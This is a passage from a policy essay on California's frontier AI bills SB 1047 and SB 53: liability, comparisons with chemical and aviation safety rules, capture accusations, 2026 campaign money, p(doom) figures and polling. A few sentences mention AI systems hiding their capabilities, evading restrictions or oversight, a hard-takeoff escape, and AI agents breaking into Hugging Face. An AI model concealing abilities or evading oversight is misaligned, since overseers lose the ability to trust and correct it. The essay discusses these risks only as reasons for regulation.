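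Even in the bill's final form, the duty is less ordinary when a stranger misuses the model. Members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 wrote that it would make developers of open models (those whose weights anyone can download) liable for other people's misuse. Lessig replied that misuse alone created no liability, because the state would also have to show that the developer had failed to take reasonable care. He was right about the text, but that care had to extend to modified copies. In opposing essays for the Los Angeles Times, Simon Last, who co-founded the software company Notion, argued that cyberattacks and biological weapons were already illegal and that the bill added a way to prevent the harm, while Paul Lekas, who works for a software industry association, compared the bill to stopping production of a medicine because someone had overdosed.

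The computer scientist Scott Aaronson supported the bill in a blog post, *In Support of SB 1047*. He had just finished two years at OpenAI, which opposed the bill, and held no equity in the company. In the comments, he described a hypothetical developer that learns from its own tests that a model can help people start a pandemic, trains the model to refuse such requests, and then publishes the weights. Someone else removes the refusals within a day, and a third person uses the result to kill ten million people. Aaronson would hold the developer partly responsible. He wrote that if fear of liability kept the developer from publishing, the law would be working as intended.

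A commenter, Nick Moran, imagined a more careful developer that removes all virology from its training data. An attacker later combines the published model with secret research documents and a second model specialized in viruses. Moran thought the developer could have prevented this only by never publishing the model. SB 1047 excluded harm from combined software if the model had not materially contributed to the harm. Otherwise, a court would have asked whether the developer had acted sensibly. Moran's developer would have had a good but not certain defence, and companies tend to dislike uncertainty on that scale.

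Another commenter objected that reasonable care would make every company file much the same safety plan, since the best defence in court is to have done what everybody else did. If the shared plan had a flaw, all the companies would fail together. But courts don't have to accept an industry's habits. In 1932 a federal appeals court found a tugboat company at fault for lacking working radios, although most of the trade hadn't adopted them. Under SB 1047, too, comparison with other developers was relevant but not conclusive.

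Aaronson also argued that anyone who finds the idea of AI causing serious harm ridiculous should have no objection to liability, which has real consequences only if the harm occurs. That argument works for the liability provisions but not for the safety plan, the tests and the yearly audit, which cost money whether or not anything goes wrong. Andrew Ng, the Stanford computer scientist and investor, complained to KQED about such costs, asking whether start-ups should be paying lawyers and auditors to guard against "purely hypothetical risks". But large developers would have paid the direct costs, and start-ups would have been affected mainly if those developers stopped sharing their models.

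### Why a convinced doomer might not care

Aaronson agreed with Calvin that a supporter of SB 1047 needn't be a doomer. He argued that a convinced doomer who, like Yudkowsky, expects a "hard takeoff" might even find the bill "basically irrelevant". In a hard takeoff, an AI system learns to improve itself and soon far exceeds human abilities, and Aaronson wrote that the bill would then be "a piece of tissue paper in the path of an approaching tank". The bill would make the most difference if the dangers of AI grew gradually and left governments time to respond in steps, as they did with earlier technologies.

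The bill's value depends on how quickly the danger grows and how much warning it gives. A yearly audit can't keep up with a system that transforms itself in a week, and an incident report due within 72 hours could arrive after the developer had permanently lost control. The threat of a lawsuit influences a company only if people will survive to sue it. If the danger grows slowly, each of these provisions is useful. For example, if a criminal steals a model and uses it in a failed attack on a water system, the developer can report the theft, auditors can look for the same weakness elsewhere, and the legislature can tighten the rules before someone tries again.

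Aaronson's argument is strong for hard takeoffs and weaker for other kinds of doom. His summary of SB 1047 left out its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. That ban would appeal to a doomer who expects tests to reveal a dangerous system in time. Some people who think extinction is likely also expect it to come slowly. Aaronson also set aside the bill's "unknowable second- and third-order effects", which were part of its appeal to some worried supporters. One commenter on his post expected the law to be poor but wanted humanity to start practising its response to "AI doom". Another still thought superintelligent AI would kill everyone, but supported the bill because it might prevent smaller harms in the meantime. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who saw a 50 percent chance of superintelligence by the end of 2027, backed it because he thought companies shouldn't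 write and grade their own safety exams.

Anybody could accept some of these reasons, but critics distrust the hope that the bill would be practice for later laws. They see SB 1047 as a "stalking horse". Once legislators accept that people worried about AI catastrophes deserve a say, the objection goes, those people will keep asking for more until they have killed the industry. Aaronson called this the only version of the opposition that made sense to him, but replied, correctly, that it would defeat any regulation of AI. His own tissue-paper argument makes the suspicion more reasonable, though. If SB 1047 could do little against extinction, its extinction-minded sponsors probably valued it more for what might come next.

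### Chemical plants, airlines and voluntary AI standards

Supporters often compared the bills to safety rules for other products. Bengio cited food, electrical appliances and building codes, and Last cited cars, airplanes and prescription drugs. Such comparisons are easy to make in an opinion piece, so it helps to compare the duties in the bills with those in other safety rules.

The rules for chemical plants are perhaps the closest match to the bills. Under the federal Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a Risk Management Program for sites that hold more than a "threshold quantity" of a listed substance, according to the compliance publisher J. J. Keller. For chlorine the threshold is 2,500 pounds. The duties in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (2019) include a worst-case analysis, a five-year accident history, compliance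 audits and incident investigations. Airlines must run a safety management system, a documented process for finding hazards, reducing them and checking the results. The third comparison is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in 2023 for voluntary use by any organization.

| | SB 1047 and SB 53 | Chemical plants | Airlines | NIST framework |
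|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | A very large training run, with a cost test (SB 1047) or heavier duties for high-revenue companies (SB 53) | More than a threshold quantity of a listed substance | A federal certificate to operate an airline | Nothing, because use is voluntary |
| Written plan | Yes | Yes, with a worst-case analysis | Yes | Recommended |
| Standard of conduct | Reasonable care (SB 1047) or compliance with the company's own plan (SB 53) | A general duty to run a safe plant, plus detailed rules | Detailed rules, plus a duty to manage hazards | No binding standard |
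| Incident reports | Within 72 hours (SB 1047); within 15 days, or 24 hours if urgent (SB 53) | Immediate for large releases, under related laws | Immediate for accidents and some serious incidents | Recommended, without a deadline |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit (SB 1047), none (SB 53) | Government inspections, and outside audits in some cases | Government inspections | Independent review recommended |
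| Whistleblower protection | Yes, narrower in SB 53 | Yes | Yes | None |

Almost every duty in the two bills has a counterpart, and most of the counterparts are stricter. The clearest exception is SB 1047's yearly outside audit. According to *EPA RMP Rule Amendments*, a note from the safety consultancy Primatech, chemical plants normally audit themselves every three years and need a third party only in specific situations. The EPA introduced third-party audits in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2017), withdrew them in 2019, and restored them in 2024 for plants that have had an accident, both times in rules of the same title. Chemical companies had made the same complaint about outside audits, so a company could object to SB 1047's without any theory about doomers.

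Chemical plants and airlines face government inspectors, but California has no equivalent for AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that enforcement of SB 53 would have to depend on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. Aviation is also stricter about release. The Federal Aviation Administration must approve the design of a new type of airliner before it carries passengers, whereas SB 1047 left the first judgement about unreasonable risk to the developer.

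The NIST framework is weaker evidence of ordinary practice because nobody has to follow it. It does show that a mainstream federal agency had endorsed much the same approach before Wiener introduced either bill. NIST also advises organizations to safely halt development and use of a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks. SB 53 has no such provision. SB 1047 required developers to consider NIST's guidance. The members of Congress who opposed the bill wrote that it required firms to "adhere" to that guidance, and Lessig corrected them.

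### Rules written before the accidents

The comparison fails mainly because chemical and aviation regulators were dealing with failures that had already happened and that engineers largely understood. Congress ordered the chemical accident rules in 1990, six years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Aviation rules grew out of decades of crash investigations.

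A chemical plant's risk paperwork is meaningful because the plant knows how to calculate the danger. For the worst-case analysis, it typically assumes that its largest vessel of toxic gas empties in ten minutes, then calculates how far the cloud would travel and how many people live within that distance. An AI developer has no comparable formula. Lekas correctly objected that there were "no universally accepted technical standards" for measuring the risk of a frontier model. The thresholds differ too. More chlorine means a bigger cloud, but computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, which is in turn a rough guide to the harm it may cause. The Assembly committee's staff acknowledged that models above SB 1047's threshold might turn out to be completely harmless, while a model trained with a tenth of the computing power might someday cause a critical harm.

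A written plan can miss the real danger even in an industry with a long accident record. In 2013 a fertilizer storage facility in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. The company had filed a risk management plan for its ammonia gas, but the ammonium nitrate that exploded wasn't on the EPA's list of chemicals that require one. President Obama responded with the executive order that led to the 2017 amendments. If a regulator with decades of experience can overlook a common fertilizer, it makes sense to have modest expectations of plans for AI models that nobody has built yet.

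Ng told KQED that the fundamental fault of SB 1047 was that it regulated hypothetical risks instead of concrete ones. A commenter on Aaronson's blog compared the bill to regulating the first car makers before anyone had died in a car accident. Aaronson replied by asking whether nuclear power should have gone unregulated until the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. That is a good example, because the federal government had been licensing reactors since the 1950s. But those officials already knew from the atomic bombs what radiation does to people, so they had a better idea of what they were guarding against than California's legislators did. Lessig made a similar point about bioengineering, which governments regulate although there is little evidence that it has caused mass casualties. Rules that come before the first disaster therefore have precedents, but they are less typical than the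 comparisons with cars and medicines suggest, and they need a reason for not waiting.

Stelling and colleagues give several reasons to make rules now rather than later. Some harms from AI could be global or irreversible, which would remove the chance to learn from a first accident. Abilities may improve faster than safeguards, and competition may push companies to put speed first. AI systems may also hide what they can do or get around the restrictions placed on them. Only the last of these is a distinctively doomer worry. An engineered virus that killed a million people would also be impossible to recall, and people don't need to expect extinction to think one such accident would be too many. Someone who considers even that far-fetched has less reason to prefer rules now. The Hugging Face attack has given regulators one serious incident to study, which is still far less than an accident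 record like aviation's.

### How large the harms have to be

Lessig wrote that existential risks were "not SB1047's direct concern", and the best evidence for this is the bills' thresholds ($500 million in damage in SB 1047, and $1 billion or 50 casualties in SB 53). Disasters of this size already happen without AI. In 2017 Russian military hackers released malware known as NotPetya, which spread through companies around the world. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion, 20 times SB 1047's threshold and 10 times SB 53's. Insurers and police would have reason to worry about a model that could carry out an attack a tenth as bad, even if they had no concern about existential risk.

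The low thresholds were already in an early version of SB 1047, so they weren't a late concession to opponents. That version used mass casualties and $500 million in damage, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and had a far stricter standard of conduct than later ones. If the sponsors had wanted a law about extinction alone, they could have set the thresholds thousands of times higher and avoided some of the opposition. But sponsors who mainly feared extinction could still have wanted low thresholds, to catch a disaster in its early stages.

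Critics can reply that the kinds of harm are more revealing than the amounts. The opposing members of Congress called SB 1047 "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks", at the expense of misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. Lessig compared this to rejecting a bill on wildfires because it does nothing about floods. His comparison, like Wiener's point about other bills, answers the complaint that SB 1047 was too narrow, but it doesn't explain why the bill lists these particular harms. The AI safety movement had been warning about biological weapons, autonomous crime and escape from human control for years, and a critic can see in them an extinction scenario reduced to something a legislature would accept. The Assembly staff, who had framed the bill around extinction, gave critics further support by quoting an open letter that demanded a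 six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

If a widely used chatbot gave wrong medical advice and 60 patients died, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk wouldn't cover it, because bad advice isn't one of the three listed causes. Someone who had started from ordinary product safety would probably have included that case. But governments were worrying about bioterrorism and attacks on power grids long before anyone worried about rogue AI. A sceptic has least use for the clause on evading human control. SB 53 also makes large developers explain how they manage the risk that a model will get around oversight inside the company. A sceptic who wants the rules on weapons and cyberattacks would have to accept some extra testing and a few more pages in a document the company has to publish anyway.

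## The case that business interests or dislike of AI companies drive support

Some commentators think many people support frontier AI safety bills for reasons outside the debate over doom and ordinary prudence. They suspect that AI companies back safety rules for commercial advantage, or that people who resent the companies will back anything that hurts them. Either motive could exist alongside sincere worry about AI. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that bans on Sunday liquor sales drew support both from Baptists, who disapproved of drinking on the Sabbath, and from bootleggers, who liked having a day without legal competition.

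### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry or a single company gains enough influence over regulation to use it for its own benefit. A large company may welcome an expensive rule because smaller rivals can't afford to follow it. The company may also help write a weak rule to keep legislators from writing a strict one.

David Sacks made the best-known charge of this kind as the White House's AI adviser. On October 14, 2025, about two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

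Sacks was replying to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) called the idea that safety talk is just a commercial tactic a "convenient line" for people who want AI to go faster. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the investor also defended the company. Hoffman had opposed SB 1047, so someone could oppose that bill without believing that Anthropic's concern about safety was a pretence.

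Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and the White House echoed it the next month, when Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for more government oversight. Vice President JD Vance said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse" for so many AI companies to beg for regulation. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) also quoted Trump's remark that Amodei was "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* quoted Trump asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them. That question is hard to reconcile with Vance's remark, because executives trying to capture their regulators would ask for rules that hurt others, whereas Trump assumed the rules would ruin the companies asking for them.

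Brian Merchant, a journalist hostile to the AI industry, also accused Anthropic of serving its own interests. In October 2026 Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft federal bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of harm on about the scale of SB 53's thresholds. In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, Merchant (2026) called the draft a "bad joke". He argued that the company was setting its own terms, which would require it to do "very, very little" and would drain the political will for anything stronger. He also objected that the draft would override some state laws. An Anthropic spokesperson described the proposals as "sensible policies" the company had been advocating since June, according to Mother Jones (2026).

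Sacks and Merchant use the same phrase for opposite complaints. Sacks thinks the rules Anthropic favors are heavy enough to crush start-ups, while Merchant thinks they are so light that Anthropic would barely notice them. The California bills weaken Sacks's argument, at least on direct costs, because few start-ups come near SB 1047's training-cost threshold or the revenue above which SB 53's heavier duties apply.

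Sacks's argument would be stronger if it focused on open models, which many start-ups build on and which developers might stop publishing for fear of liability. Anthropic sells access to its models without releasing the weights, so it would lose little and might gain customers. It would also find a law based on written safety policies cheaper to follow than its rivals would, since its policy scored highest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues graded. These advantages are real, but they would have been larger under SB 1047 than under SB 53, which has no ban on risky releases and creates no liability for harm done by modified copies.

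### Which companies supported the bills

Most of the largest AI developers fought SB 1047, though they should have wanted it if it had been a plan to protect them from competition. OpenAI wrote that it supported the intent behind some provisions but that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, and Meta warned that the bill would make California a worse place to develop AI, according to ThePrint. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the national business lobby, asked Newsom to veto the bill because it considered the bill premature and duplicative of federal work (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024).

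Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, found that the most intense opposition to the bill came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm said it was defending "little tech", but it had invested in OpenAI, and its co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on the board of Meta. A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral and would prefer a national law.

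Among the large developers, Musk's xAI supported SB 1047. Scott Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten that opponents had called the bill a Trojan horse for the big AI companies, and that three of the biggest then opposed it. He is right that this rules out an industry-wide plot, but one or two companies could still have seen an advantage in the bill. Critics have since focused on Anthropic.

Anthropic's record on SB 1047 doesn't fit Sacks's account well. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote that it did "not support SB 1047 in its current form" and listed the changes it wanted. The most important change, according to Lovely, would have replaced most enforcement before any harm with liability afterwards. Developers would write safety plans as they saw fit, and a developer would share the blame for a catastrophe if its plan fell short of good practice and this contributed to the harm. Safety groups were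 disappointed, and a researcher at a leading AI company told Lovely that colleagues working on safety were annoyed. Anthropic also belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill.

After the August amendments, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original and the version it had suggested. The company wrote that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was "not certain of this" and still found some parts worrying. The letter was closer to a cautious withdrawal of opposition than to support, which is how Alexander counts it, and Newsom could have quoted it to justify either signing or vetoing the bill. Anthropic later backed SB 53 without such reservations. As of September 2026, no other AI laboratory had fully supported any of the major state or federal proposals, according to the Hindustan Times.

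A company that wanted to burden its competitors would normally ask for stricter rules, but Anthropic asked for looser ones on SB 1047. It also wasn't "principally responsible" for either California bill, since it sponsored neither and Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around the report of Newsom's working group. Merchant's version fits the record better, because the law Anthropic supported most warmly lets developers choose most of what goes into their own safety plans. But a company that sincerely wanted some regulation, and thought regulators knew too little to write the tests, would have done the same, so the letters don't show which description is true.

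### Actors, unions and the left

Dean Ball anticipated the second kind of outside support the day after Newsom's veto. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, he worried that AI safety advocates would respond to defeat by allying with unions, campaigners against disinformation and others with a general dislike of technology. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host close to effective altruism, had just publicly asked whether people worried about extinction should join a "popular front" to back one large bill combining SB 1047 with rules on jobs, actors' concerns and disinformation.

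Ball thought the alliance had already begun. Encode Justice, one of SB 1047's sponsors, had recruited more than a hundred members of SAG-AFTRA, the union of film and television performers. According to Ball, these actors knew little about catastrophic risk, and some dismissed it but supported the bill because they liked anything that "hurts AI". Ball criticized the bill, but he also called the safety movement a long-term friend of technological progress and wanted it to remain one. One of his readers commented that there were "not really that many doomers" and far more people who disliked technology or capitalism, or whose jobs AI threatened.

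Alexander, on the other side, partly agrees. He says the union's letter to Newsom made it sound as if SAG-AFTRA would support almost any bill against AI, however distant from its own worries about copied voices and lost work. SB 1047 had no clause on voices, likenesses or employment, so performers had little to gain from it directly. Alexander adds that a later open letter from people in show business showed more specific interest in existential risk. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, whom he counts among the cause's consistent allies, is a long-time effective altruist. Hollywood supporters therefore included both people who shared the sponsors' fears and people who had never thought about them.

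The left-wing press was similarly mixed. Alexander quotes the socialist magazine Jacobin, which summed up the fight over SB 1047 as "capitalism versus humanity". Nathan Robinson, who edits another socialist magazine, Current Affairs, supported the bill for a different reason. He had thought most talk of AI's power was hype until he used the tools himself and began to worry about engineered viruses and large cyberattacks. That is close to the ordinary case for the bill, though Robinson also resented being put at risk by institutions the public had no control over.

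These allies probably had little effect on what the bill required. SAG-AFTRA wrote to the governor, who can sign or veto a bill but can't rewrite it. The testing and shutdown duties had already been in the text for months. At most, the union added to the pressure on Newsom, but he vetoed the bill.

Ball's prediction about the politics was largely right. By 2026, a bill could draw on much more anger at AI companies. At a Washington rally in September, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon both attacked tech "oligarchs" and demanded laws to slow AI down, according to the Hindustan Times. In November, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

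His prediction about the laws has held up less well so far. A rule on reporting dangerous incidents does nothing for someone angry about a data center, and the main frontier proposals in Congress have stayed separate from those on jobs or electricity. But Brad Carson, a co-founder of the pro-regulation group Public First, told the Hindustan Times that federal lawmakers still had to choose between covering only the most serious risks and adding issues such as children's use of chatbots. Popular anger may also bring votes to a narrow bill, since legislators can vote for one to look tough on AI companies.

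It is also easy to confuse dislike of the companies with distrust of them. Lessig's case for SB 1047, for example, rested on distrust of the companies' promises. Distrust based on how AI developers have behaved is a reason for the law's audits and whistleblower protections. Ball's complaint works only against people who would support a bill whatever was in it.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Two political networks spent heavily on AI policy in the 2026 congressional elections. Each uses super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't give money directly to candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 and wants light regulation under a single national law that would override state laws. Public First started months later to oppose it and supports stronger safeguards. Public First is linked to a nonprofit, Public First Action, which doesn't have to name its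 donors, although Anthropic has disclosed its own gifts.

Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports how much each side had raised by September. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), written just after the vote, reports the totals spent.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
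| Raised by September 2026 | $125 million | $80 million (Public First Action) |
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman of OpenAI, at least $25 million | Anthropic, about $40 million |
| Spent on the elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

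Estimates of AI groups' political funding vary with what people count. By April, Leading the Future claimed to have raised more than $140 million with its affiliates, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Stan cites a figure of $79 million in AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. That is well below the sum of the two networks' figures in the table, so those figures probably include other kinds of spending. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that Innovation Council Action, another group that favors deregulation, had pledged around $100 million.

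Anthropic gave its first $20 million in February, saying that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while large sums went to opponents of regulation, according to WYSU (2026). It barred the use of its gifts on elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal election records, found that Amodei personally gave $1 million without that restriction. Anthropic's restricted gifts can still help campaigns indirectly, because paying for a group's public education work frees other donors' money for campaigns.

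By Sledge's count, the networks spent $21.3 million of their $50.7 million in the primaries supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman and co-author of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him, and he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the RAISE Act. Leading the Future did lose some support over the race. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after protests from OpenAI employees, according to NDTV Profit.

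Leading the Future's better record in the table comes mostly from its choice of races. In the general election it spent mainly on safe seats, and Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Some of its candidates also don't share its aims. It spent more than $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Public First helped Scott Wiener win a seat in Congress.

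Pro-regulation money could explain why some politicians support future safety bills. It can't explain SB 1047 or SB 53, because Public First didn't exist until after Newsom had signed SB 53. In 2024 Wiener had political reasons not to back SB 1047, since he represented San Francisco. Someone working on the bill told Lovely that Wiener had lost many political partners because of it.

The Hindustan Times credits opposition from "the likes of" Leading the Future with weakening the California and New York laws. The timing makes this claim less convincing for California, because the group appeared only weeks before SB 53 passed and the working group's report had already pointed Wiener toward a narrower bill. The claim is more plausible for New York, whose governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Broader industry opposition did weaken SB 1047 in 2024.

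The donors also have interests beyond AI law. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and Mother Jones reports that it also spent at least $90,000 in California over the past year promoting data center construction. This is ordinary corporate lobbying, and it is a reason not to treat Anthropic as a disinterested source on the laws that would govern it.

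### What a motive can show

A speaker's motive is useful evidence about how far to trust their claims. When OpenAI warned that state laws would damage American competitiveness, it was describing costs it would bear itself, so readers should want figures from somebody else. The same goes for Anthropic's view that its own proposals are sensible. Statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight, so the industry's warnings about its own products are harder to dismiss than its warnings about regulation. But critics who accept the capture theory believe such warnings are secretly profitable, and will give them less credit.

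Knowing why a bill's supporters want it also helps readers decide which clauses to read most closely. Congress passed a federal meat inspection law in 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* had disgusted the public. The historian Gabriel Kolko later argued that the largest meatpackers wanted federal inspection because it reassured foreign buyers and was harder on small competitors. The packers did fight over the details, and their interests shaped Congress's decisions to make taxpayers rather than packers pay for the inspectors and to drop a proposal to put dates on cans. Even so, the law gave inspectors the power to condemn diseased meat.

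In an AI bill, the equivalent details are who writes the safety plan, who checks it and whether a federal law cancels stricter state laws. A developer has an obvious interest in all three. Overriding state laws would lower its costs whether or not the federal rule made anyone safer, so that clause needs its own justification even if the rest of the bill is sound.

Supporters' motives don't determine whether a law is worth its cost, but they do affect how long the support will last. Someone who backs a law because it hurts AI companies may lose interest if it turns out to hurt them very little. A company that backs a law for business advantage may ask Congress to replace it with a cheaper federal rule if one is available.

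## What supporters and opponents of the bills believe about catastrophe

People's beliefs about an AI catastrophe are easier to check than their motives, because many of them have published an estimate, signed a statement or answered a survey. Several of SB 1047's best-known supporters hold views that most people would find alarming. The label "doomer" is harder to apply to the voters who favored the bill or to AI researchers as a group.

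### Named supporters and opponents

Most published p(doom) figures for individuals come from lists that others compiled from interviews. The list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) ranges from below 0.01 percent for Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, to 99.9 percent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

The people in the table meant different things by doom, but their figures are good enough for a rough sorting. A high estimate means at least 10 percent, or a public statement that AI threatens human existence. A low estimate means a figure near zero, or a public dismissal of the danger. The columns use SB 1047 because more people took sides on it than on SB 53.

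| | For SB 1047 | Against SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| High estimate | Geoffrey Hinton (10 to 20 percent); Yoshua Bengio (20 percent); Elon Musk (10 to 30 percent); Dan Hendrycks (above 80 percent) | Sam Altman (no figure, but he signed the 2023 extinction statement), going by OpenAI's position |
| Low estimate | Some members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, according to Dean Ball, who doesn't name them | Andrew Ng (no figure); Todd O'Boyle (no figure); Yann LeCun (below 0.01 percent), going by Meta's position |

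Critics are right that some prominent supporters of SB 1047 fear an AI catastrophe. Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies today's AI systems, endorsed the bill along with Bengio, as Sunny Gandhi of the co-sponsor Encode Justice noted in CalMatters' *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point*. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Musk endorsed the bill two days before the Assembly vote. Hendrycks, another supporter, who advises Musk's company xAI, wrote that the two had discussed it a few days earlier, as The American Prospect reported, so their endorsements are not fully independent.

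Of these four, only Hendrycks thinks catastrophe more likely than not. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Bengio's figure, a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", which he gave in 2023. His article supporting SB 1047 didn't use that number or mention extinction. The one actual harm he described there came from an openly released model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography and that its developer could no longer recall.

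Altman has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", yet OpenAI opposed SB 1047. He belongs in the top right only if he shared his company's position. Dario Amodei has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. He falls between the columns because Anthropic's final letter on the bill was only mildly favorable.

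The bottom-left cell, for supporters who aren't doomers, is the hardest to fill, and it matters most to the claim that nobody needs to be a doomer to support the bills. Gary Marcus and Lawrence Lessig, two well-known supporters, look like candidates. Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for doubting the AI industry's claims, faulted SB 1047 in *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* for focusing on catastrophes and doing too little about bias, disinformation and lost jobs. He also complained that chief executives were "blithely saying that AI may well kill us all" while building as fast as they could. He supported the bill because it might make companies think harder about their conduct. Lessig's defense of the bill didn't depend on extinction either.

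Neither Marcus nor Lessig gave a probability when arguing for the bill, and a person can think extinction fairly likely without using it as an argument. Their essays show that someone can argue for SB 1047 without a high estimate, but not that their own estimates are low. Ball said the actors he mentioned dismissed catastrophic risk, but he is an opponent of the bill and thought they had backed it for bad reasons. There may also be more supporters with low estimates than there appear to be, because interviewers tend to ask for a p(doom) from people who are already talking about doom.

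Ng, who opposed SB 1047, called the risks it addressed hypothetical, and in 2015 he had compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, accused the legislature of passing laws based on "science fiction fantasies". A reader who commented on Marcus's essay argued that language models "can't do anything but model language", so the bill amounted to a government certificate for the industry's hype. This view of language models was common in 2024, but it has been hard to maintain since AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

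### Polls on SB 1047

Well-known endorsers are a small and unusual group, so polls are a better guide to ordinary supporters. Pollsters asked about SB 1047 at least seven times in 2024, and support ranged from 28 to 80 percent.

| Date (2024) | Organization | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety | California voters | 77 percent for |
| July | AI Policy Institute (AIPI) | California voters | 59 percent for, 20 against |
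| Early August | AIPI | California voters | 65 percent for, 25 against |
| August 9–12 | California Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely California voters | 28 percent for, 46 against |
| Late August | AIPI | California voters | 70 percent for |
| September 13–14 | AIPI, with Dean Ball | 1,018 likely California voters | 62 percent for, 25 against |
| September | Economic Security Project Action | Registered voters nationwide | 80 percent for |

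Nearly all of these polls came from groups with a stake in the result. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and Economic Security Project Action both had ties to the bill's sponsors, AIPI campaigns for AI regulation, and the Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. The last figure comes from Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), which appeared while Governor Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill.

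The Chamber's poll got a different result from the others, probably because of its wording. Rosenblatt (2024) published the full questions in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*. Before asking about the bill, he told respondents that experts expected AI to bring $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million new jobs to California within five years. California has only about 18 million jobs. He then said that SB 1047 would create a state agency to decide how companies could develop AI models, and would "require small startup companies to potentially pay tens of millions of dollars in fines" for ignoring "orders from state bureaucrats". He added that some people thought the law would drive companies and jobs away. The question gave no reason to support the bill and didn't mention safety.

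Wiener called this "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen". A push poll is a survey worded to change people's opinions instead of measuring them. The Chamber told The American Prospect that it had drawn the question from the bill's language. The Chamber was partly right, since the bill still provided for a new state regulator when the interviews took place, but small start-ups fell well below the bill's cost threshold. A Democratic strategist unconnected to the bill told the magazine it was surprising that opposition had reached only 46 percent.

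AIPI's own questions were fairer, though still worded in the bill's favor. In July, AIPI (2024) told respondents that the law would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they hadn't taken appropriate precautions, then summarized each side's arguments. Few people object to appropriate precautions, so that description probably raised support. Democrats favored the bill by 71 to 10 and Republicans by 44 to 33. In early August, 57 percent of Republicans favored it, according to AIPI's *Poll*, a release that also argued against the changes Anthropic wanted.

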